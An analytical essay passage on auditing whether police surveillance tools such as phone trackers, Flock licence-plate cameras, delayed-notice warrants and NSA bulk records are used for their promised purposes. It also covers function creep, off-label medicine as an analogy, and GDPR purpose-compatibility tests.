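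Extra lists help only if the auditor understands how the lists are connected. Jones, Hickman and colleagues (2014), in *Recapture or Precapture?*, used three lists to estimate the number of problem drug users in England, where courts and police refer people to treatment. Four statistical models fitted the data perfectly, so the data gave no basis for choosing among their estimates, which ranged from 288,000 to 927,000.

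Errors in matching records can also change the estimate. In *Under-Reporting of Road Traffic Mortality in Developing Countries*, the rules for deciding whether two records described the same death affected the estimate much more than differences in how likely people were to be recorded. In the tracker example, a clerk who missed 20 of the 60 matches would raise the estimate from 500 to 750.

If no use appears in both lists, the formula divides by zero and gives no estimate. Very small overlaps are nearly as bad, since the estimate is 15,000 with two matches but 10,000 with three. A common correction adds one to each count to avoid dividing by zero, but with no matches it would give more than 30,000, a figure that depends almost entirely on the added one. The lack of overlap might mean there were thousands of hidden uses, or only that the records were too vague to match. It might also mean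 that the lists cover separate systems, like the official searches and the private network's alerts in New Orleans, in which case the auditor should count each system separately.

### What counts as one use?

Suppose a police force promises to use a phone tracker to find missing children, and its records for a year look like this (the figures are invented):

| Unit | Total | For missing children | Share |
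|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Deployments | 100 | 30 | 30% |
| Investigations | 40 | 4 | 10% |
| Arrests | 25 | 1 | 4% |
| Phones scanned | 300,000 | 3,000 | 1% |

Police deployed the tracker several times in each search for a missing child, so these searches made up a larger share of deployments. They made up a small share of the phones scanned because most took place in the countryside, where there were few other phones. The police could truthfully say that 30% of use was for missing children, while a campaign group could say, just as accurately, that 99% of the people affected had nothing to do with a missing child.

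Investigations are usually the best unit for comparing actual use with a promise about which kinds of case a tool will be used for. The number of phones scanned is a better measure of the intrusion on bystanders, and the number of deployments shows how officers spent their time. As with London's live facial recognition, arrests are a poor measure because finding a lost child rarely leads to one. The auditor should choose the main unit before seeing the results, so that no one suspects the results influenced the choice.

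One person can greatly inflate a count of searches. The Institute for Justice (2026) lists the arrest of a Florida sheriff's deputy for allegedly searching plate-reader data 300 times for a woman he wanted to date. This is 300 misuses if counted by search and one if counted by target. Both counts are worth reporting, because the repetition is part of what made the alleged conduct serious.

Adding up records from shared databases can also count the same search many times. When an officer searches the nationwide network run by Flock Safety, a company that sells license plate readers, the search appears in the audit record of every agency whose cameras it covered. According to EFF, some searches by a school police force in Georgia covered more than 5,800 networks. An auditor who added up the agencies' records without removing duplicates would count such a search thousands of times, and nationwide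 searches would far outnumber local ones in the total.

### Vague labels and later explanations

"Serious crime" can cover murder and burglary, so auditors can't use a log with this label to confirm that a promise about murder cases was kept. Many labels are even vaguer. The ACLU cites an EFF finding that more than 14% of 11.4 million nationwide Flock searches had only the word "investigation" as the stated reason.

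An auditor can account for vague entries by reporting a range. If 50 of 1,000 searches are labeled "missing person" and 140 are labeled only "investigation", the share for missing people is between 5% and 19%, assuming the other labels are accurate. Leaving out the vague entries would give 5.8%, but this assumes that they have the same mix of purposes as the rest, and officers may have been vague because the purpose was unusual.

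Case numbers can help an auditor find out what a vague entry was for, but they are often missing. In Austin, Texas, more than 20% of searches in two quarters had neither a case number nor a clear permitted reason, according to the Austin Chronicle's *Emails Reveal Improper Use by APD of License Plate Reader Program*. The ACLU says that officers can enter a false number, and that an outsider needs the case file to learn anything from a real one.

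Stricter search forms don't by themselves ensure that officers enter their real reasons. The ACLU's *Despite New Updates, Flock’s Creepy Cameras Remain Major Civil Liberties Threat* reports that after Flock introduced a filter for banned search terms, officers could still get a search approved by typing "hehehe". The company then switched to a menu of reasons, which makes entries easier to count but no more likely to be true.

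Police sometimes explain an entry differently when asked about it. Delhi Township in Ohio ran 35 searches related to school pupils' addresses. After EFF inquired, the police said these were investigations of suspected false statements, not routine checks, and that they would change how they recorded such searches. In Davidson, North Carolina, the police chief said that "Employment Background" was a poor choice of words for a search about a possible breach of a protective order. These explanations may be true, but the auditor should keep the original entry, record the new explanation beside it with its date, and look for a document that predates the search and supports the explanation. If none exists, the entry should stay in its original category.

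Publishing a log can also make later entries less candid. A Texas officer wrote in the log that a search was for a woman who "had an abortion", and reporters found the entry. Flock said its audit had found no credible case of police using the system to locate vulnerable women seeking healthcare. The ACLU replied that such an audit could find only searches that officers had labelled as abortion-related, and that officers now had good reason not to mention abortion. The ACLU still wants police to keep logs, because logs have exposed abuses, but it doesn't think they are a sufficient check.

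### Successes without attempts

A police force that says it found 20 missing people with a tool may have used it to search for 22 people or for 2,000. An auditor therefore needs the number of attempts, counted by the same rule as the successes. Baltimore County's phone-tracker log meets this requirement because it lists both the targets police sought and those they found.

Attempts can also disappear from the records later. If an auditor counted only cases that ended in a verdict, the audit would miss both the cases that authorities dropped to avoid revealing a phone tracker and the harm of losing those prosecutions. Techdirt's *Police Regularly Use Stingrays Without A Warrant To Find Petty Criminals* (2015) describes authorities dropping cases for this reason.

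### When one use in a thousand saves a life

Supporters of a tool can object that a low share of promised uses proves little if one use in a thousand saves a life. The objection has some merit, and an auditor can't refute it with a short log. If one use in a thousand did save a life, the auditor would still have an 88% chance of finding no such case among 128 uses and a 37% chance among 1,000. The auditor would need about 3,000 uses with no life saved to conclude, at 95% confidence, that the rate was lower than claimed.

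But the objection is about benefit, so its supporters need to estimate that benefit. Mueller and Stewart (2014) propose a simple test for counterterrorism measures. It multiplies the likelihood of an attack by the losses the attack would cause and by the proportion of the risk that the measure removes, then compares the result with the measure's cost. If one of these numbers is unknown, an analyst can calculate how large it would have to be for the benefit to equal the cost.

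The Cato Institute (2022), a libertarian think tank, calculated that domestic counterterrorism spending in the United States would have to prevent about 4,800 deaths a year to justify its cost. It valued each life saved at $15 million, a figure from a study for the Department of Homeland Security. Islamist and far-right terrorists together had killed about a dozen people a year since 2001. Those deaths happened with the spending in place, so they don't show how many there would have been without it. But anyone defending the whole budget on these terms would have to argue that it prevents hundreds of deaths for each one that still occurs.

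The same test works for a police tool. Suppose 1,000 uses cost $2,000 each, or $2 million in all, and one of them leads officers to a kidnapped woman. At $15 million per life, the tool has to raise her chance of survival by about 13 percentage points to cover its cost. If it raised her chance from 95% to 100%, the benefit is $750,000, which is less than the cost, so the tool fails the test. If it raised her chance from 40% to 90%, the benefit is $7.5 million. After costs, that leaves $5,500 per use to set against the harm to everyone whose phone or face the police scanned, which is much harder to value in dollars.

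The estimate therefore depends on what would have happened without the tool, the baseline that was hard to establish for predictive policing. One way to estimate that baseline is to examine individual cases. The *Bulk Powers Review* (2016), by Britain's Independent Reviewer of Terrorism Legislation, did this for the intelligence agencies' powers to collect data in bulk. It found that other methods could sometimes have achieved the same aims, but would often have been slower, more dangerous or less effective. This is a serious defence of powerful tools, but the agencies supplied the case studies, so the review is better evidence that the powers can be valuable than of how often they are.

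Even a convincing rescue doesn't justify the other 999 uses, because the police could keep the tracker for kidnappings, stop using it for stolen phones, and still find the woman. Supporters might answer that officers need regular practice, or that nobody can tell in advance which search will save a life. Either could be true of a particular tool, and the police could support it with evidence, such as how often a search that began as a theft case turned into a rescue. Without such evidence, the benefits of the ordinary uses have to outweigh the harms of those same uses.

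## Which laws and auditors have made the comparison possible?

Oakland's surveillance ordinance, passed in 2018, requires an annual report to the city council on how the police used each tool and whether it achieved its purpose. Seattle passed a similar ordinance in 2017 and San Diego in 2022. In all three cities the council votes on a written policy that lists the permitted uses, so an auditor has a dated promise to work from and doesn't have to look for one in a grant application.

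The department that wants to keep the tool usually writes the report. Seattle partly addresses this conflict of interest by having its police inspector general review how often officers use each technology and whether the pattern is changing. Oakland and San Diego have boards of residents who advise the council, but the boards depend heavily on what the police give them. Departments can also leave a whole system out of a report, as the New Orleans police did with Project NOLA's alerts.

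### New York's inspector general

New York City's Public Oversight of Surveillance Technology (POST) Act of 2020 requires the police to publish a policy for each surveillance technology that describes what the technology can do and the rules for using it. An inspector general in the city's Department of Investigation must check every year whether the police follow those policies.

The inspector general couldn't carry out the first of these audits. The New York City Department of Investigation's *DOI's Office of the Inspector General for the NYPD Issues Report* (2022) explains that most of the 36 policies were too generic. Many used the same wording about who could see the data and how long the police would keep it, and some covered several technologies at once. The police had largely met the Act's requirements for publishing policies, but the policies weren't specific enough for the inspector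 general to test police conduct against them. The office made 15 recommendations instead.

Its third report, *DOI's Office of the Inspector General for the New York City Police* (2024), from the New York City Department of Investigation, covered police drones, which reportedly flew more than 4,000 missions in a year. The drone policy listed purposes such as search and rescue, recording crash scenes and helping officers at hostage situations. It also allowed "public safety, emergency, or other situations" if the Chief of Department or a delegate approved. That clause is so broad that an auditor would struggle to find any approved flight that broke the promise, though a full log would still have shown how many flights were for search and rescue.

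The police gave the inspector general flight records for the Transit Bureau only, so the office couldn't assess whether drone operations had complied with the policy. It still found some mismatches by reading manuals and purchase records and meeting officials. According to the policy, a specialist technical unit operated and supervised every flight, but at least five other units had run their own drone programmes. The policy also omitted several of the drones' capabilities, including an attachment for breaking windows.

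The police accepted all ten recommendations on drones, but they had rejected many of the 2022 recommendations. In May 2025 the city council amended the Act to require a policy for each distinct technology, and in February 2026 the police updated all their policies. The New York City Department of Investigation reports in *DOI's Office of the Inspector General for the New York City Police* (2026) that the police have now carried out, partly carried out or accepted in principle eight of the 2022 recommendations they had rejected. The new policies should give the next auditor clearer promises to test, but they won't help much if the police again hand over data on only one unit's flights.

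Inspectors can find out more when they see individual files. In 2023 the same office examined the police database of alleged gang members and found too little documentation to justify adding people to it or keeping them there, a problem that a published count of names could not have revealed.

### Secret searches, counted by offence

A delayed-notice warrant, often called a "sneak and peek" warrant, lets federal agents search a home and tell the person concerned weeks or months later. According to EFF, law enforcement insisted during the debate on the Patriot Act of 2001 that it needed this power to protect the country from terrorism.

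Congress later required an annual count, which began with fiscal year 2007, according to U.S. Courts' *Delayed-Notice Search Warrant Report*. The judge who grants or refuses a request must report it, so the count doesn't rely on the agents who wanted the search. On the reporting form, Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts' *Information on Application for Delayed Notice* (2017), the judge enters the most serious offence specified. A terrorism case that also involved drugs is therefore unlikely to be counted as a drug case, although a case that began with drugs and later became a terrorism investigation might be.

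The counts for three fiscal years look like this:

| Fiscal year | Warrants requested | Drugs | Terrorism |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 2014 | 7,627 | 78% | 28 (0.4%) |
| 2016 | 9,191 | 77% | 66 (0.7%) |
| 2023 | 16,987 | 72% | no more than about 5% |

The 2014 and 2016 figures come from the full offence tables in two editions of the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts' *Applications for Delayed-Notice Search Warrants and Extensions*. U.S. Courts' *Delayed-Notice Search Warrant Report 2023* names only the three largest categories in its text, which are drugs, fraud and weapons. Weapons offences came third with 5%, so terrorism can't have had a larger share, and the earlier years suggest that its share was much smaller. U.S. Courts' *Delayed Notice Search Warrant* lists the newer offence tables, up to fiscal 2024, which the courts publish as separate spreadsheets.

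These percentages leave out requests to extend the delay. The 2016 report's combined figures include them, which raises the drug share to 82% and lowers the terrorism share to 0.5%, because drug cases accounted for 89% of the extensions. Warrants are the better unit for checking a promise about which crimes the searches would target, since a single search can lead to many extensions, but the choice hardly affects the conclusion. The 24 warrants with no specified offence hardly affect it either. Even if all of them had concerned terrorism, its share would have been only about 1%.

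The count may not be complete. The Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts recorded 14 requests from Oregon in 2014, including extensions, and 851 in 2016. Agents in Oregon may have taken up these warrants that quickly, or judges there may not have been filing all their reports. An auditor could find out by comparing the reports with court dockets. The reports also omit what agents found, so an auditor can use them to establish the use share but not the benefit.

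Vice News quotes the defence that courts had upheld such searches for decades in organised crime, drug and child pornography cases, and that the Patriot Act merely put existing authority into statute. If so, using the warrants in drug cases was not function creep. But this defence also weakens the original argument for the power, because agents who already had it for ordinary crime didn't need terrorism to justify it. An EFF analyst told Vice News that the warrants had been rare before the Act. In about the first 19 months after September 2001, the authorities carried out just 47 such searches.

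Publishing the figures hasn't reduced the number of searches. Requests for warrants more than doubled between 2014 and 2023, and judges refused only 73 of the 16,987 requests in 2023.

A count required by law is much less reliable when it depends on an agency's own logging. Section 702 is aimed at foreigners abroad, but the FBI can search the communications collected under it for information about Americans. Officially, it made 5,518 such searches in 2024 and 7,413 in 2025. However, Just Security's *Truth Behind Section 702 Query Statistics* points out that the FBI did not track all of its searches in either year, although the law required it to, so the true totals are unknown.

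### Testing claimed successes one by one

The US National Security Agency (NSA) used to collect records of most Americans' phone calls in bulk and keep them for five years. The records showed which numbers had called each other, when and for how long, but not what anyone said. Analysts started with a number they suspected was linked to terrorism, then looked for the numbers in contact with it and the contacts of those numbers. In 2012 they used fewer than 300 starting numbers.

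The dispute over the NSA's bulk phone records programme was mainly about its benefit, rather than how often it was used for its promised purpose. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board describes a database that trained analysts could search as part of the NSA's counterterrorism mission, as the government had promised. After Edward Snowden revealed the programme in 2013, officials defended the NSA's surveillance with a list of 54 terrorism-related successes, 12 of which involved the bulk phone records.

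The Board tested those claims. Medine (2014), in *Statement of David Medine*, describes it to Congress as an independent agency within the executive branch. Its members received classified briefings and documents, so they could check, for each supposed success, what the phone records had added to what investigators already knew or could have obtained another way.

In January 2014 the Board reported that it knew of no case involving a threat to the United States in which the phone records had changed the outcome of a counterterrorism investigation. It found one case in seven years where the records had arguably helped to identify an unknown terrorism suspect. That man was not planning an attack, and the FBI might have found him anyway. More often, investigators got extra leads from the records about people they already knew, or were reassured that a foreign plot had no American connection.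 A separate review group appointed by the president concluded that investigators could readily have obtained the useful information in time with conventional court orders.

The Board's majority recommended ending the programme. Free Government Information lists separate dissents by two of the five members, Rachel Brand and Elisebeth Collins Cook. Brand argued that a preventive programme should be judged over a longer period, and not only by whether it has already been the key to stopping an unknown plot. Her objection is reasonable, because a safeguard can be useful before it is needed. But the government had offered its list as evidence that the programme was already working, and the Board was entitled to check it. Anyone who defends the programme by its future value instead needs to explain why the next seven years would differ from the last seven.

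*The Report of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board* (Senate Judiciary Committee, 2014) records a February 2014 hearing on the board's findings. Congress ended the bulk programme in 2015, though the review was only one reason. Snowden's disclosures had already caused a public outcry, and a federal appeals court had ruled the programme unlawful.

### Licence-plate logs and the "reason" field

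Outsiders have learned a lot about police searches from the logs of Flock's licence-plate cameras. Officers must give a reason for each search. *How to Request Audit Logs*, a guide from the campaign site Have I Been Flocked, distinguishes an agency's log of its own officers' searches from its log of searches by other agencies. The second log includes nationwide searches, so a request to one small police department can reveal searches by officers across the country.

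404 Media's *ICE Taps into Nationwide AI-Enabled Camera Network, Data Shows* reported in May 2025 on logs that police in Danville, Illinois, had released under a records request. Reporters used the reasons listed in the logs, such as "immigration" and "ICE", to find more than 4,000 searches by state and local police. ICE had no contract with Flock, but local officers were searching on its behalf, sometimes as an informal favour. The reporters asked the departments for explanations, and their total includes searches with only a potential immigration focus, so it isn't a count of attempted deportations. It also isn't a measure of how much of the system's use concerned immigration, because the reporters selected those searches from a much larger log for their connection to immigration.

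In Cleveland, the logs showed immigration searches of the city's cameras, which the mayor and public safety officials had repeatedly assured residents could not happen. IRTF Cleveland, the site of a local human-rights group, carries a report of 163 searches in a single month with "immigration" listed as the reason, including 55 marked "civil". Few were made by police in Ohio, while many were made by the Texas Department of Public Safety and Florida's wildlife officers, whose agencies take part in a federal programme that lets local officers enforce immigration law.

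The January log of Ball State University in Indiana lists 38 immigration searches by the same wildlife officers, according to 404 Media's *Florida's Wildlife Cops Are Searching Thousands of Flock Cameras for ICE*. Some of those 38 may well be in Cleveland's log too, so the two figures can't be added. School cameras were also part of the network, and The 74's *Local Police Aid ICE by Tapping School Cameras Amid Trump's Immigration Crackdown* found immigration searches in school districts' logs. A campaign coalition had supplied the logs, and the reporters supplemented them with their own requests.

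An auditor can sometimes learn the purpose of a search from a log that names the wrong user. Police in Loveland, Colorado, admitted sharing their Flock access with a federal agent who ran searches on behalf of ICE. The ACLU of Colorado reports that more than two dozen searches were therefore logged under the department's name. An auditor who relied on the user field would have attributed them all to local police, but the entries linked them to ICE.

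Federal agents also had direct access. 404 Media's *CBP Had Access to More than 80,000 Flock AI Cameras Nationwide* used data from three police departments to show that Customs and Border Protection had regularly searched more than 80,000 cameras. One of the departments said it hadn't known it was sharing data with the agency. The University of Washington's *Leaving the Door Wide Open* (2025) examined records from 31 law enforcement agencies in Washington state and found that at least eight had shared data directly with the Border Patrol.

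These disclosures led Flock to pause its federal pilot programmes, after police departments said they hadn't realised they were sharing access. Logs have also helped expose misconduct by individual officers. In Lynn, Massachusetts, two officers went on leave in August 2026 after an audit found a "concerning pattern" in some searches, according to the Institute for Justice.

But outsiders now get less detail. On 11 December 2025 Flock removed officers' names, licence plates and vehicle descriptions from the logs that agencies receive about each other's searches. Have I Been Flocked's *Flock Decides Cops Can't Be Trusted with Cop Data* quotes an officer's explanation that the change was meant to protect officers and active investigations. It also protects drivers, whose plates nobody should be able to obtain from a public log. However, an outsider with one of these logs can no longer spot an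 officer who searches for the same woman 300 times. The officer's own department still has the information needed to spot this, but someone there has to check it.

Flock switched to a menu of reasons in January 2026, according to Have I Been Flocked's *Disproportionate by Default*. In a statement quoted by the ACLU, Flock says a city can let another city search its cameras for a stolen vehicle while blocking immigration searches. Like the earlier filter, this control works only if officers enter the true reason. According to the campaign site, Flock doesn't log searches that its filter blocks. An auditor therefore can't see an officer try "immigration", get refused, and run the same search a minute later as "investigation". Logging the refused attempts would give auditors an easy way to find entries worth checking against case files.

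### Reporting in Europe and Britain

The EU's AI Act writes the sympathetic use cases into law. It bans police from using live facial recognition and similar biometric identification in public places, except to find missing people and victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation, to prevent terrorist attacks and other serious threats to life, or to locate people suspected of certain serious crimes. A country must first pass a law allowing such uses. A judge or independent authority must then approve each one, normally in advance, and the police must notify two regulators.

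Those regulators send annual reports to the European Commission, which must publish its own annual report using combined figures. The rules on live identification have applied since February 2025. The Act requires the reporting template to include the number of decisions on approval requests and their results, but it does not expressly require totals for each purpose. If the Commission published only the number of approvals, readers could not tell whether police were mostly looking for abducted children or for robbery suspects.

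Police who search stored images must also report to regulators every year, under the Act's rules for high-risk systems. Those rules were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them to December 2027 at the latest. Both kinds of report leave out sensitive operational data. That is understandable for an ongoing investigation, but much harder to justify for a count of last year's searches by offence.

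Britain has no equivalent annual report, so more depends on its data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office. The regulator has audited how police in Essex and Leicestershire use facial recognition, but its audit of London's Metropolitan Police, a much heavier user, has been delayed. It can examine internal records that campaigners never see. But its audits are mainly about data protection, such as whether a force has assessed the risks, trained its staff and deleted data on time. A force could do all this well even if most of the people on its watchlist had been put there for missing court dates.

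In Scotland, an auditor can't calculate a use share at all because data on police use of facial recognition are lacking.

### Which route answers which question?

| Route | Who sees the records | Level of detail | What has followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Police reports to a council | The police, who choose what to pass on | Summaries, sometimes missing whole systems | The council can change the policy |
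| Counts required by law | Judges or agencies, who send in each case or a total | Offence or number of searches, but no benefit | Public totals, with little effect on use |
| Inspectors and review boards | Officials with access to files | Individual cases, if the agency hands them over | Recommendations, some adopted after years |
| Records requests | Journalists, campaigners and residents | One line per search, with fewer fields since 2025 | Paused access and public pressure |

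The judges' reports on secret searches are the best source here for what share of uses served each purpose. They use the same categories every year, and the people who file them have no obvious interest in making terrorism look common or rare. A city could do the same at little expense by publishing the number of searches for each purpose, provided somebody outside the police department checked a sample of the entries.

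Only the Oversight Board seriously tested the benefit of a tool, and it needed access to secret files. The Board could manage the work because the government had identified the cases it counted as successes. If a police force says it used a tool to rescue a dozen children, an inspector can read a dozen files and ask in each case how else officers might have found the child. Reading every file from a year of routine searches would take far longer and would often reveal less about the benefit.

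Records requests are much better at finding uses that officials didn't disclose or didn't know about. Neither Cleveland's assurances nor a count of its own officers' searches would have revealed the searches by Florida wildlife officers. But requesters usually look for a particular abuse, and they see only the fields an agency keeps and agrees to release. A city that wants to know every use of its tool has to request the complete log, including searches by outsiders, and make handing it over a condition of keeping the tool. New York's inspector general received records of only one bureau's drone flights, despite having a legal duty to audit the drones.

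## Is a use that nobody promised a breach?

A complete log can show that police used a tool for a purpose they never mentioned when requesting the tool, but not whether that use was wrong. Some of these are uses most people would welcome.

In 2018, California investigators were still looking for the man behind a series of murders and rapes from 1974 to 1986. They uploaded genetic data from the crime scenes to GEDmatch, a public database where people post the results of ancestry tests. Partial matches with distant relatives let them build a family tree that led to Joseph James DeAngelo. *Ethics as Lived Practice*, an article on forensic genetics, recounts the search and raises the question of whether the people in the database had properly consented to such a use.

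Whether the search was wrong depends on how much the original purpose counts. The purpose could be a binding term, the good a new use does could outweigh it, or it could rule out only uses too far removed from it.

### The promise as a term of approval

Suppose a council votes for a phone tracker because the police say it will help them find kidnapped people. On the strictest view, the council has approved only that use. It weighed the intrusion on bystanders against the rescue of kidnap victims, and might have voted differently if the benefit had been recovering stolen phones. The police should therefore ask the council again before they use the tracker to investigate thefts.

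Koops's analysis of function creep helps explain why they might never ask, because each step from kidnapping to murder to armed robbery to a stolen phone seems small. In ordinary change, the tool's function stays much the same or somebody openly decides to alter it. According to Koops, people can use the term to point out the jump that the small steps hide and to call for the debate that nobody had. Koops also connects function creep with reverse adaptation, which AI Digital Ethics Utrecht's *function creep* describes as people adjusting their ends to suit the means they have. For example, a police force with an idle tracker will probably find a use for it.

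Kornweitz, in *Change as a trace of dominant norms*, objects that this account treats creep as an exception. Developers build facial recognition and other algorithmic systems to be repurposed, so new uses are normal, and people with power decide which purpose counts as the proper one. Repurposing can also do good. Kornweitz cites researchers who reanalysed a medical risk-scoring system and found that it rated Black patients as healthier than equally sick white patients. The digital-rights group Bits of Freedom similarly notes in *If we're serious about technology we need to stop creeping around* (2017) that much innovation and art would count as function creep under the usual definition.

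These objections show that a new use isn't suspicious merely because it is new, but not that the police can skip the vote. If everyone knows that a tracker can find any phone, the council has more reason to decide in advance which phones the police may look for.

The strict view works less well when the approval is vague. A reason for buying a tool isn't always a limit on its use, and a council that heard about kidnappings as one example among many didn't rule out using the tool to investigate theft. A lawful use can also be far from what the public expected. Oxford University Press describes a case before the US surveillance court in which an independent lawyer argued that the FBI's searches "go far beyond the purpose" of the law used to justify them, because some had nothing to do with national security. The judge disagreed, and the searches continued.

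### Judging by results

Someone who cares only about results would say that solving a burglary is worth just as much when the police use a counterterrorism tool to do it. What happened after the GEDmatch search supports this view. A forensics company reportedly submitted samples from 100 more cases and found 20 close matches, according to *The law of genetic privacy*. A close match is only a lead, but it might have been the only lead in some of those cases.

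Judging new uses by their results doesn't excuse all of them. Britain's Regulation of Investigatory Powers Act was meant for serious crime and terrorism, but BEEP's *Mission creep*, a page on an educational website, cites a 2009 survey that found local councils widely using covert surveillance against littering, fly-tipping and dog fouling. The benefit of cleaner pavements is too small to justify secretly watching people.

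The results of a single use also don't show its effect on trust. The Actuaries Institute's *Beware the data grab* describes officials who decided that public trust in an app mattered more than the benefits of a secondary use of its data. If people stop using an app because they fear its other uses, its original benefit disappears too. The police also learn the results only after they have searched, so when they try a tool on a new kind of case, they are guessing that it will do more good than harm.

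### How often do such guesses prove right in medicine?

Doctors often make similar guesses. The US Food and Drug Administration approves a drug for particular conditions, and the manufacturer may promote it only for those. Doctors may prescribe it for others, which is called off-label use. *Off-label Prescribing Among Office-Based Physicians* examined 160 common drugs using data from 2001 and found that 21% of their use was off-label, and that 73% of this off-label use had little or no scientific support.

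A treatment without good evidence may still work. Ladanie, Ioannidis and colleagues (2018), in *Off-label treatments were not consistently better or worse than approved drug treatments*, gathered 25 comparisons of off-label and approved drugs from randomised trials. The off-label drug was significantly better in five, significantly worse in one, and not clearly different in the other 19. About 20% of trials in children find a drug unsafe or ineffective, according to UCLA Anderson Review. But researchers are more likely to run trials of promising uses, so neither figure measures how often off-label prescribing in general is justified.

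Some of the failures were serious. Hormone replacement therapy was approved for symptoms of the menopause, but doctors also prescribed it to prevent heart disease, until a randomised trial showed that it increased the risk of both heart disease and breast cancer. Kadiyala, Chenoweth and Watanabe (2025), in *Off-label policy through the lens of trazodone usage and spending*, give this example and explain why such mistakes can last. In 2019 at least 85% of US prescriptions for trazodone, an antidepressant, were off-label, mostly for insomnia. Spending on it for insomnia that year was about $195 million, roughly ten times the cost of a typical approval trial, but the companies that sell it have little reason to pay for a trial that could end those sales. A police force that already uses its tracker to find stolen phones has just as little reason to test whether that use does any good.

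The best evidence on harm comes from Quebec, where doctors must record the reason for every new prescription, as The Hospitalist's *An arena of the unknown* explains. *Association of Off-label Drug Use and Adverse Drug Events* (2016) used these records to follow 46,021 patients. After adjustment for other differences, the rate of harmful drug events was 44% higher for off-label use than for approved use. The rate was 54% higher when the off-label use lacked strong evidence, but only 10% higher when it had strong evidence, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The evidence for a use therefore mattered more than whether a regulator had approved it, and researchers could discover this only because doctors had recorded why they prescribed each drug.

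There are good reasons to give police less freedom to adopt new uses for their tools than doctors have to prescribe drugs off-label. The patient who bears the risk of a drug hopes to get better and can usually refuse it, but bystanders whose phones connect to a tracker bear the risk of a search that doesn't directly benefit them, that they don't know about and that they can't refuse. A drug has also passed trials for at least one condition, while police tools often go into service without any trials. And the doctor who prescribes a drug off-label is rarely the person who persuaded the regulator to approve it, whereas the police often make the promise about a tool and then choose how to use it.

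Requiring evidence for new uses, without banning them, may reduce poorly supported ones. *Off-label drug use in China after the Physician Law (2021)* reports that in one hospital's obstetrics department, poorly supported off-label use among inpatients fell from 30% to 9% in the year the law came in. The comparison covers only one department before and after the law, so something else may have caused the fall.

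### When is a new purpose compatible with the old one?

European data protection law falls between the strict view and the results-based one. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), formally *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), lets an organisation reuse personal data for a new purpose if the person consents or if a necessary and proportionate law allows it. Otherwise, the new purpose must be compatible with the old one. To judge compatibility, the organisation must consider the context in which it collected the data, especially its relationship with the people concerned, and the possible consequences for them. It must also consider the link between the two purposes, the nature of the data and the safeguards.

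The Regulation gives the factors no weights, so two honest assessors could reach different answers. According to Thomas Helbing's *Change of Purpose (Article 6(4) GDPR)*, the EU's highest court requires the link between the purposes to be concrete, coherent and sufficiently close. An organisation that passes the test still needs a lawful basis for using the data.

Police work in the EU falls under a separate directive with a different test. Its *Article 4 Principles relating to processing of personal data* allows police and prosecutors to use data for another law-enforcement purpose if the law authorises it and the use is necessary and proportionate to that new purpose. They don't have to show that the new purpose resembles the old one. But the EU's Court of Justice distinguishes purposes quite finely. In a Bulgarian case from 2022, a prosecutor had collected a man's data while treating him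 as a victim and later used them to prosecute him. Wahl reports in *CJEU Ruled on Scope and Concepts of Law Enforcement Data Protection Directive* that the judges held investigating and prosecuting to be different purposes, so the prosecutor had to meet both conditions.

Legislators can also declare a purpose compatible, so that nobody has to weigh the factors. The UK's version of *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council*, as amended in 2025, lists such purposes, and a minister can add to the list with Parliament's approval if the addition safeguards certain public interests.

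Whether an unpromised use is a breach depends largely on how broad the stated purpose was. Investigating theft is far from "finding kidnapped people" but fits easily within "fighting crime". *Interest Creep* (Fox, 2014) describes how American courts let vague interests such as "national security" and "child protection" expand to cover quite different government concerns.

### A tracker approved for kidnappings

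Suppose the council's police use their tracker in 200 searches in its first year. Ten are for kidnapped people, 160 are for stolen phones and 30 are for murder suspects. The council approved it for kidnappings only. (All the figures are invented.)

On the strict view, 190 of the 200 searches broke the terms, including all 30 for murder suspects. The council would probably have approved those 30 if the police had asked.

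To judge the results, an auditor needs to know what the searches added. Suppose the police used the tracker to recover 80 stolen phones, but the owners could have located 60 of them with an app. The tracker then added 20. It also found 12 murder suspects, four of whom the police would otherwise have missed. If each search picks up 500 bystanders' phones, the police scanned 4,000 bystanders for each extra phone and 3,750 for each extra murder suspect. The intrusion per extra result is almost the same, but catching a murder suspect is worth far more than recovering a phone. The murder searches look justified and most of the phone searches don't, although a search for a phone taken in an armed robbery could be an exception.

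The GDPR's test would not strictly apply to most of these searches, even if the police were subject to it. It covers the reuse of data an organisation already has, whereas police who switch on a tracker to find a stolen phone are collecting new data. It would apply if they kept the numbers from a kidnapping search and later checked them against a list of stolen phones. But the council could borrow the test for the tool itself. Murder is closely linked to kidnapping, since both involve a threat to life and a kidnapping can become a murder. Phone theft has little connection to kidnapping beyond the device. The kind of data and the safeguards are the same in both cases, so they don't change the answer. The police directive's test would probably give the same result, because it is hard to call a tracker necessary when the owner's app could find the phone.

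The three approaches therefore differ less than they first seem to. All of them count against the routine searches for stolen phones. They differ on murder cases, mainly over whether the police may use the tracker before the council has voted. An emergency clause could resolve this by letting the police use the tracker for an unlisted threat to life, provided they report the use within a few days and stop if the council refuses to add the purpose.

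### What should follow a mismatch?

The obvious response to the murder searches is for the police to seek renewed approval by bringing the log to the council, showing what the searches had achieved and asking it to add murder to the permitted uses. GEDmatch did something similar after the DeAngelo case. *The law of genetic privacy* reports that GEDmatch changed its terms to let police upload data to identify the perpetrators of homicide and sexual assault, which implicitly excluded other crimes. Its founders said more people supported such searches than objected. Compliance with such a list still needs checking. *Recreational Genetic Databases, Artificial Intelligence, and Forensic Genetics* warns that police may gradually extend a technique justified for the gravest crimes to others, and calls for published statistics and independent audits.

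For the stolen phones, the council could narrow the terms to exclude theft without violence. Unlike withdrawing the tracker, this would keep it available for kidnappings. But narrower terms are useless if the police can leave searches out of the log.

With a sunset date, the approval expires unless the council renews it, so the council looks again even if nobody has discovered a mismatch. The police also have to show that the tool is worth keeping. The date shouldn't come too soon, because the council could learn little from ten kidnapping searches a year about how many lives the tracker saves. Renewal can also become a formality, so the council should decide in advance what evidence it will want.

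Withdrawal makes sense when the promised use brings no benefit, or when the police have hidden other uses. Concealment is arguably the better reason, since a council can't enforce terms on searches it doesn't know about.

None of these measures helps people whom the police have already searched. A court can exclude evidence that police obtained outside the terms, though a guilty person may then go free. Bystanders could at least have their data deleted, and people wrongly accused could be told which tool led the police to them. Deletion works best before the data spread. *Criminal Data Function Creep* (Lageson, 2026) describes how criminal records feed automated background checks and cause further harms there, which erasing the original police file might not undo.

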